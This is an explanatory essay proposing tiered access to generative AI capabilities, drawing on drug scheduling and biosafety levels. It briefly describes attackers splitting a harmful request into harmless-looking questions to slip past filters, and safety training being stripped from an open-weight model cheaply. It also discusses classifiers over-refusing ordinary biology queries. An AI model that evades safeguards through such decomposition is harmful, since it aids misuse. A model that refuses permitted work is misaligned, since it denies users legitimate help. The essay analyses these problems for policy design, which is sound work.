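# Graded Access Tiers for Generative AI Capabilities, Modelled on Drug Scheduling

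## What would it mean to put an AI capability on a schedule?

Graded access is a proposal for governing generative AI, software that produces text, computer code, images, sound or scientific designs on request. A developer or regulator would sort what these systems can do by the harm it could cause, and users would have to prove more about themselves as the potential harm rises. A generative capability is any one thing a model can do for a user, such as writing code that breaks into a computer, designing a protein or cloning a voice. An access tier is a category that sets who may use a capability and what they must prove first. Verification means checking that proof, which may concern an identity document, a professional credential, a stated purpose or the security of the user's laboratory.

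The idea borrows partly from drug scheduling. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 puts drugs into five schedules based on their accepted medical use in the United States, their potential for abuse and how likely abuse is to cause dependence. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Controlled Substance Schedules* lists heroin in Schedule I, the strictest, and some codeine cough syrups in Schedule V, the loosest. Those who make or supply the drugs must register with the agency and guard against diversion, the leak of a legal supply into unauthorised hands. These rules exist because the law has to keep medicines within patients' reach while protecting the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025).

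Biosafety levels are numbered the other way, from 1 for the lightest precautions to 4 for the heaviest. Each level combines work practices, protective equipment and building design for handling infectious organisms. A risk assessment determines the level, as the trade magazine Lab Manager explains, so two laboratories may handle the same organism at different levels if one grows far more of it. Unlike a drug schedule, which applies to a substance, a biosafety level therefore applies to a particular piece of work.

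### Why reading the request is not enough

Many capabilities are dual use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: making vaccines draws on some of the same knowledge as making biological weapons, and the knowledge that protects a computer system also helps to attack it. The overlap can be unexpected. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists had to isolate the toxic parts of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives this example in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains why the company's filters block so much biology.

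Developers deal with dual use mainly through safeguards, which block or limit a model's answers. Some safeguards are refusals trained into the model. Others are classifiers, smaller AI systems that run alongside the model and look for forbidden requests or outputs. Both rely on the text of the conversation, which often doesn't show whether a dual-use request is legitimate.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates the dilemma with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does an attacker who wants a virus that antibodies will miss. If both send the same question, a filter that checks only the text must treat them alike, so it either refuses the researcher (an over-refusal) or helps the attacker (an under-refusal). Attackers can exploit under-refusal by breaking a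 plainly harmful request, which the filter would stop, into a series of ordinary-looking questions that it lets through.

A model can't rely on what users say about their purpose, because an attacker can also type "I work on vaccines". Wybitul argues that context helps only if it is hard to fake, so it has to come from outside the conversation, such as from an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate.

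An example with invented figures shows how such a check helps. Suppose that one asker in 10,000 means harm, and that helping that person does 100,000 times as much damage as helping an honest asker does good. Answering everybody then does about ten times as much damage as good, so the system should refuse everyone, including the 9,999 honest askers. Now suppose that among people who hold a biosafety certificate, only one in a million means harm. The expected damage drops to a tenth of the good, and the system should answer them. The certificate separates askers into two groups with different odds of meaning harm, though it doesn't reveal any individual's intentions. It stops being useful once attackers can get or borrow one as easily as researchers can.

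A better classifier helps up to a point. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. The gains came on questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, where the text was enough to show that the request was harmless but the first classifier had missed this. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and for those subjects Anthropic promised "trusted access pathways" that would check the user.

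The missing fact is sometimes about someone other than the user. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, observes that a technical filter may be unable to tell consensual sexual content from non-consensual. The difference is whether the person depicted agreed, and the same question arises with a cloned voice. A professional credential would not show consent in either case, so a tier for such capabilities would have to require proof of consent itself. Asking for more proof as risk rises is therefore a little too simple, because the kind of proof has to fit the kind of harm.

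### Hosted access and open weights

Checking users requires someone who can turn them away. With hosted access, the developer can do this because it keeps the model on its own servers, and users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. But with open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run the model on their own machines.

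The difference matters because most controls operate after release. A developer that hosts a model can watch for abuse, limit usage, close accounts, update safeguards or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude that none of these controls work on a downloaded copy. The copy's built-in safeguards are also weak. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing. They grant that open weights have benefits, including private use, independent auditing, adaptation to neglected languages and less dependence on a few companies, and they want to keep weights open for less capable systems.

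Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that practical know-how has no "sweet spot" where a developer could publish enough of a model for good uses but too little for bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with the chatbot DialoGPT. Worried about offensive output, they released it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could either do nothing with it or find substitute code online and use it fully. Someone who shares information also cannot take it back or stop recipients from passing it on.

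Limiting downloads to approved people gives only partial control. Solaiman notes that the releasing organisation cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their credentials or the files, though requiring approval still makes access somewhat harder. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

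### From staged release to structured access

The first prominent attempt to release an AI model in stages came in 2019. In February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that OpenAI feared the model would be used for fake news, email impersonation and automated abuse on social media, and wanted time to learn from the smaller versions before releasing the larger ones. Meanwhile, four research organisations studied the unreleased versions under special arrangements, some of them legal agreements, and so were in effect a small verified tier.

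When the trial ended in November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the scores rose from 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version to 6.91 for the largest. This small increase made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version. By August, though, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 on their own.

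GPT-2's delayed release is weak evidence about access tiers. The monitoring covered public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues warned that it could miss states and sophisticated criminals. A lack of visible abuse could also mean either that the delay worked or that the model was never much use to abusers.

OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3 in 2020. It kept the weights and gave approved users access through a web interface and an API, and anyone building an application on the model needed approval for that as well. Shevlane took this as an early example of structured access, in which the developer lets people use a model without handing it over, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what, and for which purpose. Controls on modification and reproduction keep users from altering or rebuilding the model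 to get around the use controls. Shevlane found the same pattern in laboratories that print DNA to order and have to screen customers' orders.

Solaiman, by then at Hugging Face, replaced the choice between open and closed with a gradient of six levels, based on releases from 2018 to 2022: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open releases make outside research easier and control harder. The gradient describes choices a developer makes when releasing a model. Toh and Jain instead want public bodies to administer rules about who may obtain which systems.

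### Model, capability, user

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, and its approval process for GPT-3 sorted users and their projects. A schedule modelled on drug law would also have to sort capabilities, and it helps to distinguish these three kinds of sorting.

Whole models are the easiest thing to sort, since each has a name, a developer and a release date. Toh and Jain use three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier systems, and assign each system to the highest tier that any one criterion indicates. But a general-purpose model has many capabilities. If it can write poems, repair spreadsheets and advise on virology, its virology capability determines the tier for all three.

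Sorting by capability avoids that. Roland and colleagues loosely define a capability as "the ability to perform a particular type of task". Different users could get versions of a model with different sets of capabilities, or capability profiles. If every profile includes general knowledge, and a developer can switch four sensitive fields on or off independently, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles. Training a separate model for each profile, with the excluded fields left out of its training data, would be the most secure option but far too expensive for the largest models. Refusals and classifiers are cheap, but they leave the capability inside the model, where a determined user may still draw it out. Roland and colleagues instead propose training one model with removable parts, each holding one field such as virology or nuclear physics. They have shown this on models of up to 5 billion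 parameters, which is small by current standards.

Access to a capability can also depend on who the user is. In June 2026 Anthropic offered a single underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, and to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

### The proposal

A schedule for generative capabilities combines the second and third kinds of sorting. It assigns each capability to a tier, and the system provides that capability only to users who have met the tier's requirement. The model matters because it contains the capabilities and somebody has to host it. Most capabilities would stay open to everyone, some would require an identity check, some would require a professional credential, and a few would be closed to everyone. The first three examples below follow Wybitul's illustration for pathogen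 biology.

| Tier | What the user must prove | Example in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nothing | Basic knowledge |
| Identified | Who they are | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method |
| Credentialed | Identity and a professional qualification, such as a biosafety certificate | Detailed questions about viral surface proteins |
| Closed | No proof is enough | Direct help with building a biological weapon |

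Companies already run partial versions of this. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many cybersecurity and biology queries to the company's current public model go to weaker models instead, unless the user's team has passed a verification programme. The proposal would turn such company rules into a common list, with stated reasons for each capability's tier.

Writing a schedule is harder for AI capabilities than for drugs. Heroin is a specific chemical, and a laboratory can test a powder for it. A capability is the ability to perform a type of task, and types of task have no such clear boundaries. Virology includes a pupil's homework on influenza, a doctor's question about a vaccine and a plan to help a virus evade immunity, and whoever writes the schedule has to decide whether to list these as one entry or fifty. A single entry would require the pupil to hold a biosafety certificate,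 while fifty would require the system to recognise, in the middle of a conversation, which one applies.

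## How does a drug get its schedule?

Drug law avoids part of that difficulty by listing substances one by one, usually by chemical name. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* (2018), which contains the Controlled Substances Act, has a few entries that look more like capabilities. One entry, for synthetic cannabis, covers any substance from five chemical families that laboratory tests show to activate the CB1 receptor, through which cannabis acts on the brain. Defining a drug by what it does in this way works only if there is an agreed test. Most entries are just names, so the hard question is which schedule each substance belongs on.

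### Who decides, and on what grounds

Congress wrote the original lists in 1970 and can still add, move or remove a drug by passing a law. It needs no scientific findings to do so, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Congress used this power in July 2025 for chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl, in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025).

Other decisions fall to the DEA, which acts for the Attorney General. A case can begin with the DEA itself, with the Secretary of Health and Human Services or with a petition from any interested party. The DEA gathers data and asks the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation, which the department leaves to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines. The statute gives eight factors to consider:

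1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
2. scientific evidence of its effect on the body
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it
4. how people have abused it in the past and how they abuse it now
5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious that abuse is
6. any risk to public health
7. its tendency to cause psychological or physical dependence
8. whether it is an immediate precursor (a direct chemical ingredient) of a drug already under control

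The health department assesses factors 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, and the scientific side of the other three. If it recommends against controlling a drug, the DEA cannot control it. If it recommends control, the DEA reviews the evidence on all eight factors, publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and offers a hearing. Opponents can challenge the final rule in a federal appeals court.

It is not entirely clear how far the health department's advice binds the DEA. The Justice Department addressed the question in an April 2024 opinion, during the dispute over moving marijuana to a looser schedule. It concluded that the health department's scientific findings bind the DEA only until formal rulemaking begins, according to the campaign page *DEA Cannabis Scheduling*, which quotes the opinion. The health department's view on whether a drug has an accepted medical use does not bind the DEA at all. A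 law enforcement agency therefore decides a largely medical question, subject to review by the courts.

The eight factors alone don't determine a drug's schedule, because the statute gives them no weights and sets no score at which control begins. *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design* (Lawrence and Pozen, 2026) quotes another scholar who described them as "somewhat mysterious", and an old health department memorandum that called most of them vague and redundant. To place a drug in a schedule, the DEA must also make the findings that the statute prescribes for that schedule.

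| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US | Dependence if abused |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None, and no accepted safety under medical supervision | No finding needed |
| II | High | Yes, perhaps with severe restrictions | Severe |
| III | Less than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical, or high psychological |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited compared with III |
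| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited compared with IV |

Schedules III, IV and V have no absolute thresholds, so the DEA places a new drug in one of them largely by comparing it with older drugs. The criteria also leave out drugs with no accepted medical use and only a modest potential for abuse, which aren't risky enough for Schedule I and lack the medical use that the other four schedules require. The DEA has insisted on putting any drug without an accepted medical use in Schedule I. Robert Mikos, a law professor whom Lawrence and Pozen cite, argues that it should stop doing so. Any system that sorts by both danger and usefulness, as one for AI capabilities probably would, needs a place for every combination of the two.

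If an international drug treaty obliges the United States to control a substance, the DEA bypasses this process and chooses the schedule it thinks most appropriate, without making the usual findings.

### A fixed menu of controls

Congress wrote a package of controls for each schedule. The DEA chooses a drug's schedule but then has little say over which controls apply. It can't decide, for example, that one Schedule II painkiller is safe enough for refills.

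Under all five packages, manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and prescribers must register with the DEA, and a drug may pass only between registrants until it reaches a patient, who doesn't register. Registrants count their stock every two years and record what they receive and pass on. For a drug in Schedule I or II, the buyer must also submit a written order, and a copy goes to the DEA. The DEA must set production quotas for each class of drug in those two schedules (DEA, 2024). For certain opioids, it must also estimate how much is diverted from the legal supply and lower the quota to match.

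Pharmacies may not refill a Schedule II prescription, according to the medical reference StatPearls (2025). A doctor who phones one in during an emergency must send a written version within seven days. Schedule III and IV prescriptions are limited to five refills in six months, according to a DEA chart reproduced by DRCNet, a drug-law reform group.

| Schedule | Examples | Who registers | Prescription | Refills | Production quota | Records |
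|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Heroin, LSD | Manufacturers, distributors, researchers | Not allowed | None | Yes | Stock counts, transfer records, order forms |
| II | Fentanyl, morphine | Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies, prescribers | Required | None | Yes | Stock counts, transfer records, order forms |
| III | Ketamine, testosterone | As for II | Required | Up to 5 in 6 months | No | Stock counts, transfer records |
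| IV | Diazepam, tramadol | As for II | Required | Up to 5 in 6 months | No | Stock counts, transfer records |
| V | Pregabalin | As for II | Not required by this Act, but the purpose must be medical | As the prescriber allows | No | Stock counts, transfer records |
| None | Alcohol, caffeine | Nobody | Not under this Act | Not under this Act | No | None under this Act |

Lawrence and Pozen find only three models of control in these five schedules. Schedule I prohibits drugs, with a narrow exception for approved research. Schedules II to V all allow access through a prescriber and differ mainly in how strictly they control the supply. Everything else is outside the DEA's special controls, including coffee and most prescription medicines. The DEA has estimated that 10% to 11% of American prescriptions are for controlled substances.

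The AI proposal has one more level, where users only have to prove their identity. Drug law has something similar outside the five schedules, for chemicals such as ephedrine that have ordinary uses but are also used to make illegal drugs. Sellers must record transactions, report them to regulators and limit how much each customer buys.

Screening is much stricter for companies than for doctors. A company that wants to make a Schedule I or II drug must register every year, and the DEA must first find that this is consistent with the public interest. For Schedules III to V, the DEA must register the company unless it finds that this is inconsistent with the public interest. The company has to keep Schedule I and II drugs in a safe, steel cabinet or vault, run a system for spotting suspicious orders and expect an inspection every year. Doctors register for one to three years at a time and need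 only a solid, locked cabinet. Lawrence and Pozen call doctors' registration "almost ministerial", meaning close to automatic for anyone with a state medical licence. Until 1984 the Justice Department had no power to refuse a licensed doctor, and refusals are still very rare.

Doctors then decide which patients get the drug, and the Act leaves that judgement almost entirely to them. They can be prosecuted for unauthorised prescriptions, but in *Ruan v. United States* (2022) the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove a registered doctor knew a prescription was unauthorised, or intended it to be. Patients therefore don't have to prove anything to the government, but they must persuade a professional who could lose their licence. Under Wybitul's scheme for AI, a researcher with a biosafety certificate would get answers directly, with no outside professional judging each request. That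 is quicker and more private, but it relies more on the certificate.

### Heroin, fentanyl and alcohol

A drug's schedule depends on whether it has an accepted medical use as well as on how dangerous it is. In the United States, heroin is in Schedule I and fentanyl is in Schedule II, although fentanyl is many times more potent. Both have a high potential for abuse and can cause severe dependence, but American doctors use fentanyl for pain and anaesthesia and don't use heroin. The DEA's *Drugs of Abuse* (2020) lists fentanyl brand names such as Duragesic and Sublimaze. British doctors do prescribe heroin for severe pain, under the name diamorphine, so accepted medical use depends on a country's medical practice as well as on the drug itself.

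FDA approval of a product can even put the same molecule in different schedules. Dronabinol is a form of THC, the main psychoactive ingredient of cannabis. It is in Schedule I by default, Schedule II as an approved oral solution and Schedule III as an approved capsule.

These tests do not apply to alcohol, because the Act's definition of a controlled substance excludes alcoholic drinks and tobacco. Without the exemption, alcohol might well belong in Schedule I, since it has a high potential for abuse and drinking it is not an accepted medical treatment. Putting it there would have brought back Prohibition. Congress gave no explanation for the exemption, according to Lawrence and Pozen, but it almost certainly did not rest on a finding that alcohol is safe.

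An AI schedule modelled on drug scheduling would put a dangerous capability with many established professional users in a less restrictive tier than an equally dangerous one with none. That is defensible, because closing off the first would disrupt more people's work. But the tiers would not be a ranking of danger, and a capability that the public already uses every day may be left off the schedule.

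### Britain's two lists

In US law, a drug's schedule affects both how people must handle it and how severely courts punish its misuse. Schedules correspond only loosely to penalties, which also depend on the particular drug and the amount. For example, dealing in large quantities of heroin (Schedule I) or cocaine (Schedule II) carries the same sentence of ten years to life.

Britain sets penalties and access rules separately. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 puts drugs into Class A, B or C, and the class fixes the maximum penalty. The maximum for possession is seven years in prison for Class A, five for Class B and two for Class C. The Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001 put the same drugs into five schedules, which govern who may possess, prescribe and supply them and what records they must keep. Heroin is in Class A but Schedule 2, so a dealer can face a life sentence while a hospital can give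 the drug to a dying patient. LSD is also in Class A but is in Schedule 1, so in general doctors cannot prescribe it in the ordinary way and researchers need a government licence. Khat, a leaf that people chew as a mild stimulant, is in Class C, the lowest class, but also in Schedule 1, the strictest schedule.

This arrangement would suit AI. How much a user should prove before getting access is a separate question from how severely to punish someone who lies to get it, and a single tier number would tie the two together.

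Britain's drug classes can concentrate on harm because the handling schedules deal with medical use. *The Destructive Capacity of Drug Abuse* (Fox, Oliver and Ellis, 2013) describes the classes as a system that takes account of each drug's harms and risks. That description can be checked against expert rankings of harm.

### Ranking drugs by harm

*Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) is the best-known ranking of drugs by harm. David Nutt, a psychiatrist, had founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs after the British government dismissed him as its chief drugs adviser. Members of the committee and two invited specialists met for one day and scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to the user, such as death, dependence, mental impairment and the loss of relationships, and seven covered harm to others, such as injury, crime, family breakdown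 and economic cost.

*Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* explains the scoring. On each criterion the most harmful drug gets 100 points, and zero means no harm. The panel then compares the drugs that scored 100 on different criteria, to judge how much the worst case of crime, say, matters beside the worst case of dependence. Those judgements become weights, and a drug's total is the weighted average of its scores:

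H = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₆s₁₆, where the weights add up to 1.

Alcohol came first with 72 points out of 100, ahead of heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Much of alcohol's total came from harm to others.

| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

The harm scores had almost no correlation with the drugs' legal classes (0.04). Ecstasy, LSD and magic mushrooms are all in Class A, but each scored below 10.

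Critics object that the weights are subjective. *Psychopharmacology of Methamphetamine in Relation to the United Kingdom Sentencing Guidance* uses the scores but acknowledges that they rest partly on expert consensus and subjective weighting, and warns against treating them as sentencing tables. The reply is that every classification involves weights, and these are at least visible, so anyone who disagrees can change them. If harm to others counts at only a fraction k of the panel's weight, alcohol scores 26 + 46k and crack 37 + 17k, so alcohol stays ahead as long as k is above about 0.38. Heroin overtakes alcohol only when k falls below 0.32. Alcohol therefore stays first even if harm to others gets much less weight than the panel gave it, but not if the law should care only about harm to users.

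A single small panel might also be unrepresentative. *European rating of drug harms* (2015) repeated the exercise with 40 experts from across the European Union and got nearly the same scores, with alcohol at 72, heroin at 55 and crack at 50. This is reassuring about the choice of panel but less so about the method, because the experts used the same kind of scoring on the same number of drugs and criteria, and Nutt and Phillips co-wrote the study.

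Drug users and addiction specialists rank the harms of drugs somewhat differently. In *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments*, German drug users rated 13 substances and put heroin, cocaine and amphetamines at the top, with alcohol lower in the most harmful group. In *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics*, German addiction specialists judged alcohol particularly harmful, along with methamphetamine, heroin and cocaine. They also found current laws "somewhat incongruent" with their ranking, a smaller mismatch than the British correlation suggests.

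A more serious objection is that the scores measure a drug together with its circumstances. Alcohol's 46 points for harm to others probably depend partly on how many people drink, and heroin's points partly on its being illegal. Nutt, King and Phillips accepted that availability and legal status affect many of the harms they scored. The German specialists, for example, rated prescription opioids as less harmful than other drugs, but noted that this was not so in the United States, Canada or Australia. The drugs are much the same in all four countries, so the difference must lie largely in how people get and use them. A low score may therefore mean that a drug is fairly harmless or that its controls are working, and the ranking doesn't show which. I think this objection matters most for scheduling, because a regulator needs to know how much harm a drug would do under each possible set of controls.

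The rankings also leave out benefits, so they are a fair test of Britain's classes, which are meant to reflect harm, but a poor test of the American schedules, which depend on medical use. A harm score cannot show whether hospitals should be able to use fentanyl. AI capabilities would be even harder to score. The drug panels could draw on decades of data on deaths, arrests and hospital admissions, whereas a panel ranking AI capabilities would have to judge many harms that have not happened yet.

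## How do biosafety levels assign work to tiers?

The rankings of drug harm ran into trouble because they scored each drug together with the circumstances of its use. Biosafety rates organisms and work on separate scales, both numbered 1 to 4. Risk groups rank organisms (including viruses) by the harm they can do, while biosafety levels (BSL) rank the precautions for a piece of work. The scales are easy to confuse because they share the same numbers. Lab Manager calls the phrase "We work with a Level 3 organism" a category error, and usually a sign that somebody has skipped the risk assessment.

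### Two scales with the same numbers

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks organisms in an appendix to the NIH Guidelines, its rules for research with engineered genetic material. The rank depends on how serious a disease the organism causes in healthy adults and whether doctors can prevent or treat it.

| Risk group | Disease in healthy adults | Prevention or treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
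| 1 | None known | Not needed | Weakened laboratory strains of *E. coli* |
| 2 | Rarely serious | Often available | *Salmonella*, measles virus |
| 3 | Serious or lethal | May be available | Tuberculosis bacterium, HIV |
| 4 | Serious or lethal | Not usually available | Ebola virus |

NIH (2013) requires laboratories to assess an unlisted organism from its known and potential properties and its relationship to listed organisms, rather than placing it in group 1 by default. Drug law, by contrast, mostly leaves a new substance uncontrolled until someone adds it to a schedule. Whoever writes an AI schedule would face the same choice whenever a model gained an unclassified capability.

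Biosafety levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual that the NIH publishes with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Each level includes everything in the level below it. The table draws on *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a guide to the manual's current sixth edition from ABSA International, the professional association for biosafety specialists. The biosafety cabinet in the table is a ventilated enclosure that filters the air around the work.

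| Level | Work it suits | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood organisms that don't consistently make healthy adults ill | Gloves, handwashing, no eating or drinking, safe handling of needles, decontamination of surfaces and waste |
| BSL-2 | Organisms that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk | Limits on who may enter, an occupational health programme, a biosafety cabinet for any step that may splash or create an aerosol |
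| BSL-3 | Organisms that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | A cabinet for all work with live material, respirators where needed, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards, yearly tests of the facility |
| BSL-4 | Dangerous and exotic organisms that spread by aerosol, are often fatal and have no vaccine or treatment | Airlocks, full-body suits with their own air supply, a shower on the way out, a sealed building shell, daily checks of life support |

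BSL-4 also covers related organisms whose risk of spreading is unknown, so in the most dangerous families uncertainty is a reason for more caution.

Risk groups and biosafety levels often match, because a more harmful organism usually needs more protection. But they can differ, and guidance from the University of Illinois describes risk groups as ones that "correlate with but do not equate to" biosafety levels.

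### How a laboratory chooses a level

CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the agency's page for the manual, gives its core principle as "protocol-driven risk assessment". In other words, the laboratory starts from the procedure it plans to carry out. The editors accept that no single document could list every combination of risks and precautions. They set out six steps instead:

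1. Identify the organism's hazards, such as how it spreads and how little of it can infect someone.
2. Identify the hazards of the procedure, such as needles or steps that create aerosols.
3. Choose a biosafety level and any extra precautions.
4. Before starting, review the choice with a biosafety professional, an expert on the subject and the institution's biosafety committee.
5. Check the skills of the staff and the condition of the equipment.
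6. Revisit the assessment regularly and change the precautions if necessary.

The manual's entries on individual organisms recommend containment for specific activities. CDC's *Section VIII—Agent Summary Statements* warns that these recommendations are only the starting point for a laboratory's own assessment.

The manual is advisory, but the NIH Guidelines are mandatory at every institution that receives NIH money for research with engineered genetic material, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026). Each institution must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom have no other tie to the institution. The committee usually starts from the organism's risk group and adjusts for the procedure, the quantity and any genetic changes. It can raise the level on its own authority but needs the NIH's approval to lower it.

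Who has to approve an experiment under the NIH Guidelines also depends on the type of work, according to Nova Southeastern University's *NIH Guidelines Overview*. Deliberately giving a pathogen resistance to a drug that doctors use against it requires approval from both the NIH director and the local committee. The NIH sets the containment for cloning the genes of extremely potent toxins, and the committee approves the work. Heritable changes to an animal's genome need only the committee's approval. For some lower-risk experiments, researchers just notify the committee, and the lowest-risk work is exempt.

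In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing these rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them from engineered genetic material to all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens, while loosening the oversight of low-risk work. A single committee member could approve certain kinds of low-risk research for the whole committee, which the current rules forbid (NIH, 2026). Committees could also lower the containment for organisms in risk group 2 on their own. For groups 3 and 4, the NIH would have to approve the first request to lower containment, and committees could then approve work that the NIH had already accepted at the lower level.

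Reporting would follow the same pattern. Institutions would tell the NIH about every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, even a possible exposure, but could handle a minor scratch at BSL-2 themselves. All reports, including minor ones, would go on a public website. Comments on the draft policy closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after the NIH publishes a final version. Earlier in the year, ABSA International (2026) asked the NIH to clarify what it would enforce itself and what it would leave to local oversight. The designers of any system that splits decisions between a regulator and many local bodies have to settle that question.

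### One virus at several levels

Work with the same virus can require different biosafety levels depending on the activity. For COVID-19, CDC's *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (2020) let laboratories run routine diagnostic tests on patients' samples at BSL-2 but required BSL-3 for growing the virus in cell culture.

Testing a swab and growing the virus in cell culture involve the same organism but different work. A swab contains only as much virus as the patient shed. The standard PCR test, which detects the virus by copying its genetic material, usually begins by breaking the virus apart, after which it can't infect anyone. Cell culture multiplies live virus, and staff then have to open the flasks, pipette the contents and perhaps spin them, which can throw droplets into the air. Exposure to more virus makes an infection more likely and possibly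 more severe.

At the other extreme, people took rapid tests outside any laboratory. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) used this range of settings, from no laboratory to heightened containment, to explain why precautions shouldn't depend on the organism alone.

American drug law rarely makes such distinctions. Fentanyl in a hospital is in Schedule II whether a nurse is drawing up one dose or a pharmacist is managing a cabinet of it.

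### Why the WHO gave up fixed levels

The WHO has published a laboratory biosafety manual since 1983, and many countries have based their own codes on it. Earlier editions classified organisms by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. The foreword to WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) explains that this led people to think an organism's risk group directly determined the level of laboratory it needed. The risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence.

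Laboratories following the fourth edition separately judge how likely an exposure or release is and how bad the consequences would be, then combine the two judgments in a simple matrix.

| Consequences | Exposure unlikely | Exposure possible | Exposure likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Medium risk | High risk | Very high risk |
| Moderate | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Negligible | Very low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

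The organism has the most influence on the row, and the procedure, staff and building have the most influence on the column. The risk group alone is therefore not enough to determine both. The WHO gives the example of a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. Location also matters, because an escaped organism is likely to spread further in a population that has never been exposed to it.

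A laboratory then compares the result with the risk it is willing to accept. Core requirements, such as good hygiene, training and waste handling, apply to all work. If they leave too much risk, the laboratory adds heightened control measures that suit the hazard. Maximum containment measures, which resemble BSL-4, are for work where an escape could be catastrophic. If the risk is still unacceptable, the work should not go ahead.

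The WHO manual still uses tiers, but laboratories in the middle tier can choose controls individually. For example, a laboratory can add respirators without also rebuilding its ventilation, whereas a drug schedule imposes a fixed package of controls.

Cost was a large part of the reason. The WHO wants laboratories with unreliable electricity and few trained staff to be able to offer diagnostic tests safely. A review cited by the WHO found that human factors caused most recent laboratory infections, so an expensive building may be the wrong place to spend money. Fixed levels can require costly precautions for low-risk steps with a dangerous organism, and can make risky steps with a milder one seem safer than they are.

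Flexibility also has drawbacks. The WHO acknowledges that the results of risk assessments may vary considerably between laboratories, even with standard templates. It also warns laboratories not to accept more risk just to avoid paying for precautions, a temptation that a fixed rule would remove. An inspector can quickly check whether a BSL-3 room has two sets of doors, but has to read and understand a risk assessment to judge whether the laboratory needed them.

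The United States has kept its four biosafety levels, although many laboratories also use an unofficial "BSL-2+", a BSL-2 room with some BSL-3 practices. The future of risk groups is less certain. In its 2026 request for comment, the NIH asks whether they are still a useful baseline, particularly for genetically modified organisms. An organism's risk group reflects what its natural form does, and engineering can change how the organism behaves.

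### Select agents: vetting the person

Biosafety levels are meant to prevent accidents. A BSL-4 suit protects its wearer but doesn't stop the wearer from stealing a vial. The US select agent programme deals with theft and deliberate misuse. Congress greatly strengthened it in 2002, after someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001. According to CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the programme covers organisms and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health and safety. It also covers some that threaten animals or crops.

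An institution that wants to hold a select agent must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture. Everyone with access must pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks them against disqualifications set by law. These include a serious criminal conviction, unlawful use of a controlled drug and, for foreigners, citizenship of a country that the United States designates as a sponsor of terrorism. Registered institutions may send agents only to each other and need authorisation for each transfer. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, even a person who carries a package by hand must have passed the assessment.

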